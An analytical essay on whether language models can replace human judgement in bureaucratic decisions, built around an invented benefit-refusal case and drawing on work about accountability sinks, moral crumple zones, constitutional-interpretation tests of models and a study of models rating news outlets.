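# Whether language models can substitute for human judgement, and who answers for a decision when the text is generated

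## What decisions, judgement and accountability are

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in reply to a request. Given the file on a case, a model can write an assessment, propose an outcome, set out reasons and draft the letter announcing the result. For most of administrative history a person had to write those documents, and whoever wrote them had usually read the file and decided what to do. Whether a language model can substitute for human judgement therefore depends partly on how well it performs, as with any tool, and partly on who answers for the outcome when nobody composed the reasons for it. Critics hold that generated text can take the place of a decision that someone should have made. Most of the concepts in the dispute are older than the models and come from public administration, management writing and research on industrial accidents.

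### Outputs, recommendations and decisions

In an invented case, a woman claims a sickness benefit and misses the medical assessment the agency asked her to attend. The rules let the agency refuse a claim when the claimant misses an assessment without "good reason", which they do not define. Her file holds the claim form, a letter from her doctor, a record of the missed appointment and a note of a telephone call the next morning, in which she said her father had fallen and she had spent the day with him in hospital. The agency refuses the claim.

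A language model could have played any of four parts in that refusal. It could have sorted the file by pulling out the dates, summarising the doctor's letter and placing the case in the queue for missed appointments. It could have recommended an outcome by showing an officer the line "refuse: no good reason given". It could have drafted the refusal letter after the officer had chosen to refuse. Or it could have triggered the refusal, if the agency's software had acted on the model's answer and closed the claim before any officer opened the file.

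An output is anything the model produces, such as a summary, a label or a letter. A recommendation is an output that proposes an outcome to someone who is free to reject it. A decision is a choice made by a person or body that others can hold to account for it. Under these definitions, a model never makes decisions. When the software closes the claim automatically, the decision-maker is the agency that connected the model to the payment system. It made the decision once, for all claimants, before this woman applied. Statutes and courts have their own tests for what counts as an automated decision.

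In practice, a recommendation can have the same effect as a decision. If an officer has two minutes for each file and accepts every proposed refusal, the software formally only recommends, but the claimant is no better off than if it had closed the claim. Sorting can also determine the outcome. If the summary leaves out the telephone call, an officer who reads only the summary will find no reason in it and refuse the claim.

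Engineers graded such arrangements long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. It also proposes ten levels of automation, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish summarises in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) as running from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Sorting, recommending and triggering all fit this scheme. Drafting the letter of refusal has no obvious place in it, because the scheme describes the control of a system, and the letter does not control anything but justifies a decision.

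### Judgement and discretion

Judgement means weighing the particulars of a case when no rule settles the answer. Checking whether a claim form arrived before a deadline takes no judgement because it only requires comparing two dates. But if the claimant missed the deadline because their father fell, someone has to judge whether that is a good reason, which depends on how bad the fall was, whether someone else could have gone to the hospital, and whether a call the next morning was soon enough.

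Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official or employee to choose among permitted outcomes. It belongs to the post, whereas judgement is something the person in the post exercises or fails to exercise. An officer with wide discretion may exercise no judgement, for instance by refusing every claimant who misses an appointment. Another officer may judge a claimant's reason for missing one excellent but have to refuse because the rules require it. A computer system can therefore reduce an official's discretion without weighing anything itself, for instance by offering only a "refuse" button.

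### Accountability

In politics, the word "accountability" often serves as general praise. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the popular concept to a dustbin of good intentions and proposes a narrower one that researchers can check against actual practices. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may face consequences. In the benefit case, the actor is the officer or the agency, and the forum could be a tribunal hearing an appeal, an ombudsman, an auditor, a professional body or a minister who must in turn answer to parliament.

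Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences; some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish.

The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. An agency that published the instructions it gives its model would be transparent and would give a forum useful material, but publication alone does not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the software does not qualify either, because accountability comes after the conduct. A refusal letter also falls short if the claimant cannot question it or take it to a body that can, because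 the claimant has only received information.

A language model can generate explanations and answer follow-up questions, which covers the conversational part of the relation, but it cannot lose a post, pay damages or suffer disgrace. Elish likewise accepts that people cannot hold non-human entities to account in ways that serve justice. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, and in practice it is hard to find out which one. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. For the refused claim, the contributors might include the official who drafted the rule, the manager who bought the software, the company that trained the model, the contractor who wrote its instructions and the officer who pressed the button.

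Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign liability. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, or hold each individual liable in proportion to their contribution. He considers individual liability by far the most morally adequate. Treating the organisation as the actor is easier, because the forum need not work out which official did what. Individual liability depends on evidence of what each person contributed, and a letter generated by a language model provides little such evidence.

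### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, coined the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine*. In an interview with Salon, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defined it as a mechanism that creates a decision with no identifiable human owner.

Davies's standard example, which the blog 250bpm reprints in *Accountability sinks*, takes place at an airline gate. An attendant tells a passenger that the airline has given their seat to someone with more frequent flyer points. The passenger protests, but the attendant can do nothing, and company policy does not let the passenger speak to someone who can. It would be unfair to blame the attendant, who is only applying rules set higher up, and the passenger cannot reach anyone else. Davies points out that the airline speaks as an anonymous corporation, while the passenger has to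 reply as if to a fellow human being.

In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies argues that a sink must break a link to work, so that feedback from the affected person cannot change how the system operates. He also states what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that law, the gate attendant is not accountable for the lost seat.

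The two descriptions of a sink, the missing owner and the broken link, do not always fit the same case. Suppose the agency's software refuses claims with no officer involved, but any claimant who telephones gets a fresh hearing the same week and the agency corrects the software when it errs. No individual owned the refusal, yet feedback works. If instead a named official signs every refusal and throws away the complaints, the decision has an owner but the link is broken. The broken link is the better test because an investigator can follow a complaint and see whether anything changes. Davies leans toward this view in the Salon interview, saying that the feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability as such.

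Accountability sinks are not always bad. Davies, who set out to write a book condemning them, concedes that a modern economy cannot run on individuals taking every decision personally, and that in a courtroom people want the judge to follow written rules instead of private prejudice. 250bpm extends this defence with the case of an air traffic controller in Los Angeles who, in 1991, cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway. Thirty-five people died. The controller told her supervisor about her mistake and later testified to the investigators, and no one punished her. 250bpm argues that her candour could do more for safety than her dismissal, since it directed attention to how the tower worked. This is in slight tension with Bovens's insistence on consequences, though his definition requires only that they be possible and allows them to fall on the organisation.

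Another of Davies's stories concerns human review, in which a person checks a system's output before it takes effect. In April 1999 a cargo of 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol airport without import papers, and staff put them through an industrial shredder on a government department's orders. The airline, KLM, later said that its employees had made an "assessment mistake" by obeying. Davies observes, in the passage that 250bpm quotes, that the only safeguard was a vague hope that workers would disobey a sufficiently grotesque order. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow ninety-nine instructions and refuse the hundredth. An officer who approves a model's recommendations all day is in much the same position.

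### Moral crumple zones

In an accountability sink, nobody is blamed, but Elish studied accidents in which people blamed the wrong person, or at least too few people. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who has limited control over an automated system but absorbs the responsibility when it fails. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

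Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators inferred it from a misleading tank reading. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, was similar. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft failed to recover from a stall. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

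Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors were still considering charges against the driver when Elish wrote. Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. The authorities said that she had been streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging application. The board also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, and found that switching off the car's automatic emergency braking had increased the risk.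 Although the outcome resembles a crumple zone, Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. Elish's concept fits the case best as a claim about how people share out blame, which allows that the operator may deserve some of it.

The operator does not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. Elish suggests that this case differed because the failures came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had almost no means of noticing them. She argues from a few well-known accidents and the reporting on them, so readers cannot tell from her article how often moral crumple zones form. In the benefit office, the obvious person to blame is the officer who pressed "accept". One office could even produce both failures in turn, if complaints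 reached nobody for years and the officer then took the blame once a newspaper became interested.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ to a request *x* is therefore the product *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁). Developers first train the model to predict the next token well across a very large body of writing, and then train it further towards replies that people or automated checks rate highly. Many current models also generate working, token by token, before they answer. If an officer asks for a letter refusing the woman's claim, the request *x* already contains the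 outcome, and the likely continuations are reasons for refusal, such as that she had a telephone, did not call before the appointment and was responsible for attending. If the officer asks for a letter allowing the claim, the likely continuations from the same file are that no one could have foreseen the fall and that she called at the first reasonable opportunity. Both letters will read well, because the model has learned from many examples of each kind and the file has material for both. A barrister can also argue either side on instruction, but a model does it in seconds and very cheaply. A reader therefore cannot tell from the fluency of a letter whether the file supports the outcome, or whether the reasons came before it. When the model chooses the outcome itself, only experiments can show whether the reasons it gives are what produced the answer.

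### Two questions for the evidence

Two separate things may have gone wrong for the woman whose claim the agency refused. The model may have given a poor answer, and there may be nobody who answers for the refusal. To find out whether the model's answers are good enough to use, researchers have to compare them with the answers of competent people on the same files. Where no rule settles a case, they first have to say what would count as a right answer. Whether anyone answers for the refusal depends on whether some person or body can explain it, face a tribunal's questions about it, reverse it and bear consequences if it was wrong. Either problem can occur without the other. A model might treat missed appointments more evenly than the officers do and still leave claimants with nobody to complain to. An officer might sign, defend and bear the consequences of a refusal that any careful reader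 of the file would have avoided.

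## The argument that generated text takes the place of a decision

Critics of generated paperwork worry more about files in which everything is in order than about wrong answers, which usually leave a mistake for a tribunal or an auditor to find. The letter refusing the woman's benefit claim could cite the correct rule, mention her father's fall and explain why the fall was not a "good reason" for missing the assessment, even though nobody at the agency had considered whether to refuse her.

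### The premises

Several writers have supplied parts of this argument. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations require written reasons for decisions that affect people.
2. Readers take the written reasons as a sign that someone weighed the case.
3. A language model can supply the reasons without anyone having weighed the case.
4. Readers cannot tell from the text whether anyone did.
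5. Therefore a file can be complete although nobody decided the case.

The conclusion is that nobody chose to refuse this woman in particular, though the agency did choose to install the software.

Most of the argument is empirical. Anyone can look up whether an agency's rules require written reasons. Researchers could ask tribunals, auditors and claimants what they infer from a letter, and test whether they can tell generated reasons from human-written ones. The third premise is partly empirical, since it assumes that models write reasons good enough to send. But it also assumes that nothing that happens inside the model counts as someone weighing the case, which is a conceptual claim that no experiment on letters will settle. The conclusion is only that such a file is possible. How common such files are depends on whether officers read the drafts and reject the bad ones, which none of the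 premises covers.

When a model drafts the letters, a sensible letter may no longer be evidence that someone weighed the case. Let *W* mean that someone weighed the case, and *L* that the claimant receives a letter dealing sensibly with its particulars. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees the letter should multiply their earlier odds on *W* by the ratio *p*(*L* | *W*) / *p*(*L* | not *W*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts at even odds, and that officers produce a sensible letter 90 per cent of the time when they weigh the case but only 10 per cent of the time when they do not, because it is hard to write about a file without reading it. The ratio is 9, so the reader should be 90 per cent confident that someone weighed the case. Now suppose that a model drafts all the letters, and that 95 per cent of them are sensible whether or not the officer looked at the file. The letters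 are better on average, but the ratio is 1, so the reader learns nothing from the letter about whether anyone weighed the case.

### Why an organisation might want such a file

In *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on American military targeting, the historian Kevin Baker writes that an organisation that runs on formal procedure needs people who interpret the rules, notice exceptions and recognise when the categories do not fit a case. But if it admits that outcomes depend on their discretion, its procedure starts to look optional, and it loses the authority that comes from appearing to follow rules. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". Officials resolve it by exercising judgement while appearing only to follow the procedure. An officer who thinks that a morning in hospital is obviously a good reason might tick "evidence of good reason received" and allow the claim, and her manager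 would see a rule correctly applied. Because the record does not show this work, a manager looking for savings can mistake it for inefficiency and remove it without changing the procedure manual.

Organisations can also escape the bind by replacing judgement with a number. Baker takes this idea from Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). In Baker's summary, Porter argues that organisations adopt quantitative rules because numbers are easier to defend than judgement, whether or not they are more accurate. If the agency refuses every claimant who scores below 15 points, nobody can accuse the officer of refusing a particular claimant out of dislike.

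Generated reasons might serve this purpose better than a number. A claimant who receives a score can see that nobody considered her father's fall, and she can complain about that. If she instead receives a well-written paragraph about the fall, she can no longer make that complaint, even though the officer may have spent no longer on her case. This argument goes further than Porter, who wrote before language models existed, or Baker, who thinks language models play a minor part in military targeting.

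Files could also look complete without sound judgement long before anyone could generate them. Baker recounts a case from the work of Jon Lindsay, a naval intelligence officer during the Kosovo war of 1999 who later studied how the military selects targets. The CIA nominated a Yugoslav procurement directorate for bombing. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the location from three outdated maps. The aircraft struck the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists. Lindsay wrote in his journal that it was "an immense error, perfectly packaged". The State Department knew that the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database of facilities did not include the new address. Several reviews missed the mistake because each relied on the one before. An analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts on the night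 of the strike, but when asked about collateral damage he could not put a concern into words.

The embassy case supports the second and fourth premises, since reviewers took the paperwork as proof of checks that nobody had independently made. It also shows that an organisation can produce such paperwork without a language model, which matters for one of the objections below.

### Plausible text and hidden choices

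Readers may accept generated reasons because they sound fluent and confident. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that listeners treat both qualities as signs of accuracy. In a mock-trial study they cite, jurors rated confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. In another, people believed a highly confident eyewitness over a cautious one and discounted misplaced confidence only after experiencing it. These habits work reasonably well with human speakers, who tend to be more fluent about things they know, but a language model is fluent about nearly everything.

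Quattrociocchi and his co-authors use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people have an answer without judging for themselves. They stress that this condition does not depend on errors. An officer who signs a generated refusal without reading it has not judged the case, even if the refusal is right in every detail.

They are less consistent about the source of the problem. In the paper, they call epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi bases the idea partly on an experiment in rating news sources and calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. An agency could address a flaw in how officers read by requiring them to record their own view before seeing the model's output, but no change in the officers' habits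 would remove a flaw in the architecture. The argument about complete files requires only the flaw in reading, which is also the easier of the two to test.

Even a reader who examines the reasons closely may miss unstated choices in the text. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the law professors Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether, under the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission. The amendment restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. Both models gave coherent and persuasive answers, but they reached opposite conclusions and differed over whether to apply the literal meaning of "soldier". Any answer depends on whether the amendment's wording counts for more than its purpose, whether its original or present meaning governs, and how much weight practical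 effects deserve. Judges disagree about all of these questions, and a judge who saw only one of the two answers might not realise that it depended on them.

Coan and Surden then had both models write opinions on two questions that had recently come before the Supreme Court, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. They posed each question in four ways: with no method of interpretation specified, as a liberal judge, and as an originalist with either a short or a long description of that approach. Originalists hold that the Constitution means what the public understood it to mean when it was adopted. The two models agreed on all eight prompts, but their answer could depend on how the prompt described originalism. On abortion, the short description led both models to uphold state bans before a fetus is viable. The long description, which added that the original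 meaning is often unclear and that judges may then consult precedent and moral reasoning, led both to strike the bans down. (On affirmative action, the article's table and text give different results for the long description.) When Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments, both models reversed themselves on all eight prompts.

Coan and Surden call this an illustration, not a robust experiment. They report single answers from 2024 models, which developers have since replaced. The request for reconsideration was also slanted, since it listed arguments on only one side and told the model to "rewrite your decision", which a model could easily take as an instruction to change its answer. The effect of the two descriptions of originalism is stronger evidence, because someone has to write a description and any description will favour some outcomes.

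Coan and Surden derive a "law of conservation of judgment" from this. When a judge consults a model in a constitutional case, the value choices are still made, but they move to whoever wrote the prompt, to the developers who trained the model, or to the chance selection of one word over another. This law is compatible with the third premise, that judgement can be missing from the file, because Coan and Surden show only that something must settle the open questions. They accept that this can happen implicitly and inadvertently. In the benefit office, an instruction such as "refuse unless the claimant shows good reason" puts the burden of proof on the claimant in every doubtful case. The contractor who typed it may never have thought about burdens of proof, and the officer who reads the resulting letter will find the burden treated as a matter of course.

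### Effects beyond the single file

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, extend the argument from individual files to the organisations that keep them. They say AI systems "short-circuit" decisions by removing moments when people would otherwise reflect on a rule or dispute it. An officer who applies the missed-appointment rule by hand to forty claimants a week may come to think it unfair to carers, and can raise this with a manager or apply the rule more gently. If a model applies the rule, nobody in a position to object sees it applied. Officers who no longer handle such cases also lose the skill, and new officers have nobody to learn from. Hartzog and Silbey add that a model has nothing at stake and no impulse to challenge its superiors, unlike Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be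 a false alarm.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) are much friendlier to the technology, but they share part of this worry in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that public services benefit from employing people with different moral dispositions, who correct one another. Ten officers will read "good reason" in somewhat different ways, which is unfair to the claimants assigned to the strict ones, but their disagreement can alert the agency to a badly drafted rule. A single model used on every file may be more even-handed but give the agency fewer chances to notice that the model's reading is wrong.

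Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are a "death sentence" for civic institutions, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They reason mainly from what the systems make easy to do, and they group language models with facial recognition and content moderation. Petrov is famous because disobedience like his is rare, and Davies warned against relying on it in his discussion of the squirrels at Schiphol. One of Hartzog and Silbey's examples even suggests a use for generated text. They write that when an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, the patient may learn only that the costs have risen, and not whether there were good reasons. That patient would be better off with a generated letter explaining the decision.

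### Whether a machine can judge at all

Some writers make the stronger claim that a machine can calculate but cannot judge, however good its answers are. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, such as the work of a judge or a psychotherapist, even if a computer could be made to do them. He thought the understanding this work requires comes from living a human life. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes "reckoning", which computers excel at, from "judgment", which he thinks requires commitment to the world and a sense of responsibility for getting it right. In his view, a system that does not care whether the woman's father fell cannot judge her reason for missing the appointment.

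Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply this view to language models. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and argue that a model does something different in kind at each stage. Two of these differences matter most in the benefit office. An officer can monitor their own uncertainty and withhold judgement, but a model "must predict". An officer also faces consequences for their own errors, which a model does not.

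Their account is too categorical in places. A model has to produce some text, but the text can be a statement that the file does not settle the matter, and the agency's software can send such cases to an officer. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply that expressions of doubt from a model are only more words. But researchers can measure whether a model expresses doubt more often in the cases it gets wrong, and if it does, those words are useful to the agency whatever produces them. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also write that nothing in the generating process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. That describes prediction from a body of text better than it describes models that developers have trained further on answers they could check.

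Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, not what it is made of, so judgement needs no particular inner source. A functionalist would say that a system is judging if it responds to the particulars of each case, including strange cases, as a competent officer would. Alan Turing took a related approach in 1950 when, as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors recount, he set aside the definition of thinking and asked whether a machine's outward behaviour could pass for a person's. A more modest position leaves open whether the machine judges and holds that only reliably good answers matter. Schmitz and Bryson lend this some support by observing that managers do not know the workings of their employees' minds either, and supervise them by looking at what they produce.

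The two sides disagree most clearly about a system that is always right, which a functionalist would let handle the claims and Weizenbaum would not. No such system exists, so the more practical difficulty is showing that a system's answers are reliably good. The agency can check an answer about whether a form arrived on time against the date stamp. But if the question is whether a phone call the next morning was soon enough, it can only compare the model's answer with those of experienced officers, who may disagree. For a case unlike any before it, there may be no officers' answers to compare. The agency therefore has the least evidence of reliability in the cases where judgement matters most. This is a problem for the functionalist, though it applies equally to new human officers.

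The argument about complete files does not depend on whether models can exercise judgement, because nobody can hold a model to account either way. Schmitz and Bryson explain that penalties could not reliably constrain a model, because an operator can design a system to respond to a penalty and can just as easily remove that response. Even if a model weighed the woman's case well, there would still be no person who had chosen to refuse her and could be asked why.

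### People rationalise and use templates too

Long before language models, officials were sending out reasons that nobody had thought about, as when benefit agencies use standard paragraphs. Psychologists have found that people sincerely report reasons that did not influence them. Court filings can run to thousands of pages, and Coan and Surden note that judges often have to rely on clerks' summaries, skim, or leave some submissions unread. Max Weber's ideal civil servant, as Schmitz and Bryson describe him, carries out a superior's order exactly as if he agreed with it, so his written reasons need not reveal what he thinks. If a document was never good evidence of deliberation, little is lost by generating it with a model.

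This objection concerns the 10 per cent figure in the earlier example. Suppose that, even before the model, careless officers produced a sensible letter 60 per cent of the time by choosing the right standard paragraphs. The ratio was then only 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and a reader who started at even odds should have been 60 per cent confident that someone had weighed the case. The model lowers that confidence to 50 per cent, a small loss. The true figure presumably varies from office to office, and an agency could estimate it by comparing old letters with records of how long officers spent on each file.

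The objection is right that the critics exaggerate how much a letter used to prove. But a welfare adviser who has seen the same standard paragraph in fifty refusals knows that nobody wrote it for this client, and can say so on appeal. Generated wording is harder to recognise because it can differ from file to file and mention details such as a hospital stay. The officer's role can also differ. An officer who refuses a claim on a whim and then thinks up a justification has still refused it, and a tribunal can call that officer, ask what happened and decide whether to believe the answer. If the officer only clicked through a queue of drafts, the tribunal can ask only how the officer approved them.

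### A written record can help the claimant

A refusal with no reasons gives the claimant nothing to dispute. If she is told that she was refused because she had a telephone and made no contact before the appointment, she can reply that her telephone was in the house while she was in the ambulance. A tribunal can check whether the reason is true and whether the law allows it, whoever or whatever wrote it. An overworked office that once sent a single line might use a model to send a full page of reasons, which a claimant's adviser can challenge.

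Schmitz and Bryson go further and argue that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent and more legitimate. They see it as continuing what files, forms and databases began, by making processes clearer and recording who did what. Their paper is partly an attack on the assumption that AI must produce "ethics sinks", by which they mean gaps in responsibility that people overlook because they mistakenly credit a machine with moral agency. Such sinks, they say, result from design decisions, and an organisation that builds one is negligent. They propose three rules:

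- Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Ensure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- Introduce AI only where it does not hinder either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are to carry out legislation faithfully and to provide long-term stability.

Under the first rule, the accountable person must have both something to lose and real room to choose, as Schmitz and Bryson require. Someone with something to lose but no room to choose is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An agency would therefore break the rule if it named an officer on every letter but gave that officer only two minutes per file.

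The second rule is harder to apply to judgement than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents, and a person can check the highlighting by reading both. To check whether a model was right that the woman had no good reason, an officer has to read the file and weigh her reason, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the agency wants to save much labour, it can check a sample of files thoroughly or every file superficially, but it cannot check every file thoroughly. Schmitz and Bryson assert that verification will always be feasible as long as laws and decisions remain readable, but they offer no case of an agency that has managed it for large numbers of files. They also concede that nothing in digital systems guarantees the records that accountability requires.

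Schmitz and Bryson's framework is nevertheless compatible with the argument's premises. The critics conclude that a complete file can exist without a decision, and Schmitz and Bryson reply that this need not happen. Both claims could be true, since one office might complete its files without making decisions while a neighbouring office using the same model does make them.

A written record also helps less if the agency can easily replace the reasons in it. If the claimant shows that her telephone was at home, an officer who had relied on that point would have to reconsider. An agency that uses a model to draft its replies can instead generate a new letter that upholds the refusal for another reason, such as that the hospital had a telephone. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors similarly write that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text. The claimant needs somebody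 who would allow the claim if her answer were good enough. A tribunal can do this even if the agency does not, but only for those who appeal.

### Time and staff may matter more than the model

Baker thinks that critics pay language models too much attention. After American forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, commentators asked what part the language model Claude had played. Baker objects that the targeting ran on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, whose essential components detect objects in images and combine data from sensors. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer queries. He thinks Maven mattered because it brought several systems together and reduced the time and number of people involved.

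He reports that about 2,000 people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of work in later exercises. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each of 20 people. Nobody can investigate a building in that time. A reviewer can confirm that the package is complete but can do little else, whoever or whatever compiled it.

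Baker's best evidence that slowness has value comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 campaign. The British officers who led some shifts in the air operations centre reconsidered risks more methodically than their American counterparts before approving strikes. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody assigned targets to shifts at random and the British also worked under more restrictive rules of engagement. Their record may owe as much to those rules as to the time they took.

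Baker makes the same case about science in *Context Widows*. He borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's term "goal displacement" for pursuing an instrument as if it were the goal. Universities began to count papers and citations as signs of good research, and researchers then produced papers and citations. Hiring committees, he writes, give each file twelve minutes. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles connected with compromised peer review and "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Baker argues that language models intensified this system but did not create it. Universities already had the problem described in the argument's first two premises, since they asked for a document as proof of thought and people found ways to supply the document.

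His objection is strong against anyone who expects an agency to solve the problem by banning language models. An officer with 72 seconds and a set of standard paragraphs will not weigh the woman's reason either. But the model is still relevant, because how far an office can cut its officers' time depends partly on how long its documents take to write. If an officer needs half an hour to write adequate reasons, a manager who allows five minutes will soon have inadequate letters, and the tribunal will notice. With a model, the letters stay good even if the officer has only five minutes, or one. An agency could test how much of the harm comes from the model alone by introducing generated letters while keeping its staff and time limits the same.

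Baker also complains that soldiers and journalists now use the word "decision" for a system's output. People still make decisions in the older sense of choices that someone has to answer for. People chose to shorten the targeting process and to treat deliberation as delay. Calling the result an AI problem, he writes, gives those people a place to hide. In the benefit office, the official who set the time limit for each file might have the most to explain, though their name appears on none of the letters.

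## Tests of language models on tasks that call for judgement

The official who set the time limit in the benefit office could reply that the model's proposals are good and leave officers little to correct. That defence depends on what "good" means, and researchers have tested models against three standards. The first is agreement, which they measure by giving a model and a group of people the same cases and counting how often the answers match. The second is process, or whether the model weighed the considerations that people weigh. The third is accuracy, which they measure by comparing the answer with something that settles the matter, such as the result of an election.

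A model can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose it agrees with experienced officers on 95 claims out of 100, but only because it refuses anyone whose letter is short, and the people with weak reasons happened to write short letters. It would wrongly refuse a claimant who gave a strong reason in two lines. The officers may also be wrong, and then a model that agrees with them is wrong too. Nothing that happens later will show whether a father's fall was a "good reason" for missing an appointment, so measuring accuracy can't settle the argument.

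### Rating news outlets

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six language models can tell reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each received the text of an outlet's homepage, labelled the outlet reliable or unreliable, placed it on a political scale and listed keywords to explain its answer. The prompt did not define reliability. Loru and colleagues compared the labels for 2,286 English-language outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* explains that NewsGuard's raters check nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors, discloses its owner and labels advertising.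 A site needs 60 points out of 100 to count as reliable.

All six models agreed with NewsGuard on between 85 and 97 per cent of the outlets it considers unreliable. Some did much worse on those it considers reliable. GPT-4o mini labelled 32 per cent of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. Both kinds of figure matter, because a program that called every outlet unreliable would catch all the unreliable ones but get all the reliable ones wrong.

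In a second comparison, Loru and colleagues checked the models' labels for 916 outlets against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts outlets into low, medium and high credibility. Agreement often exceeded 90 per cent for the low- and high-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three quarters of the medium outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. The models had only two labels available, so neither result is clearly wrong. But medium outlets require the most careful weighing of faults against merits, and their labels depended heavily on which model was used.

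The errors also had a political pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models misclassify legitimate right-leaning journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. They do not think the pattern reflects a partisan preference.

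The best evidence of how the models reach their answers comes from a test that gave them only each outlet's web address, without its homepage. Loru and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision *P* (the share of outlets given a label that deserve it) and recall *R* (the share of outlets deserving the label that receive it) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the page hardly helped it. Both models seem to have relied largely on what they had learned about the outlets in training, as people do when they recognise a famous newspaper. A benefit claimant has no reputation in the training data, so this kind of success would not carry over to her file.

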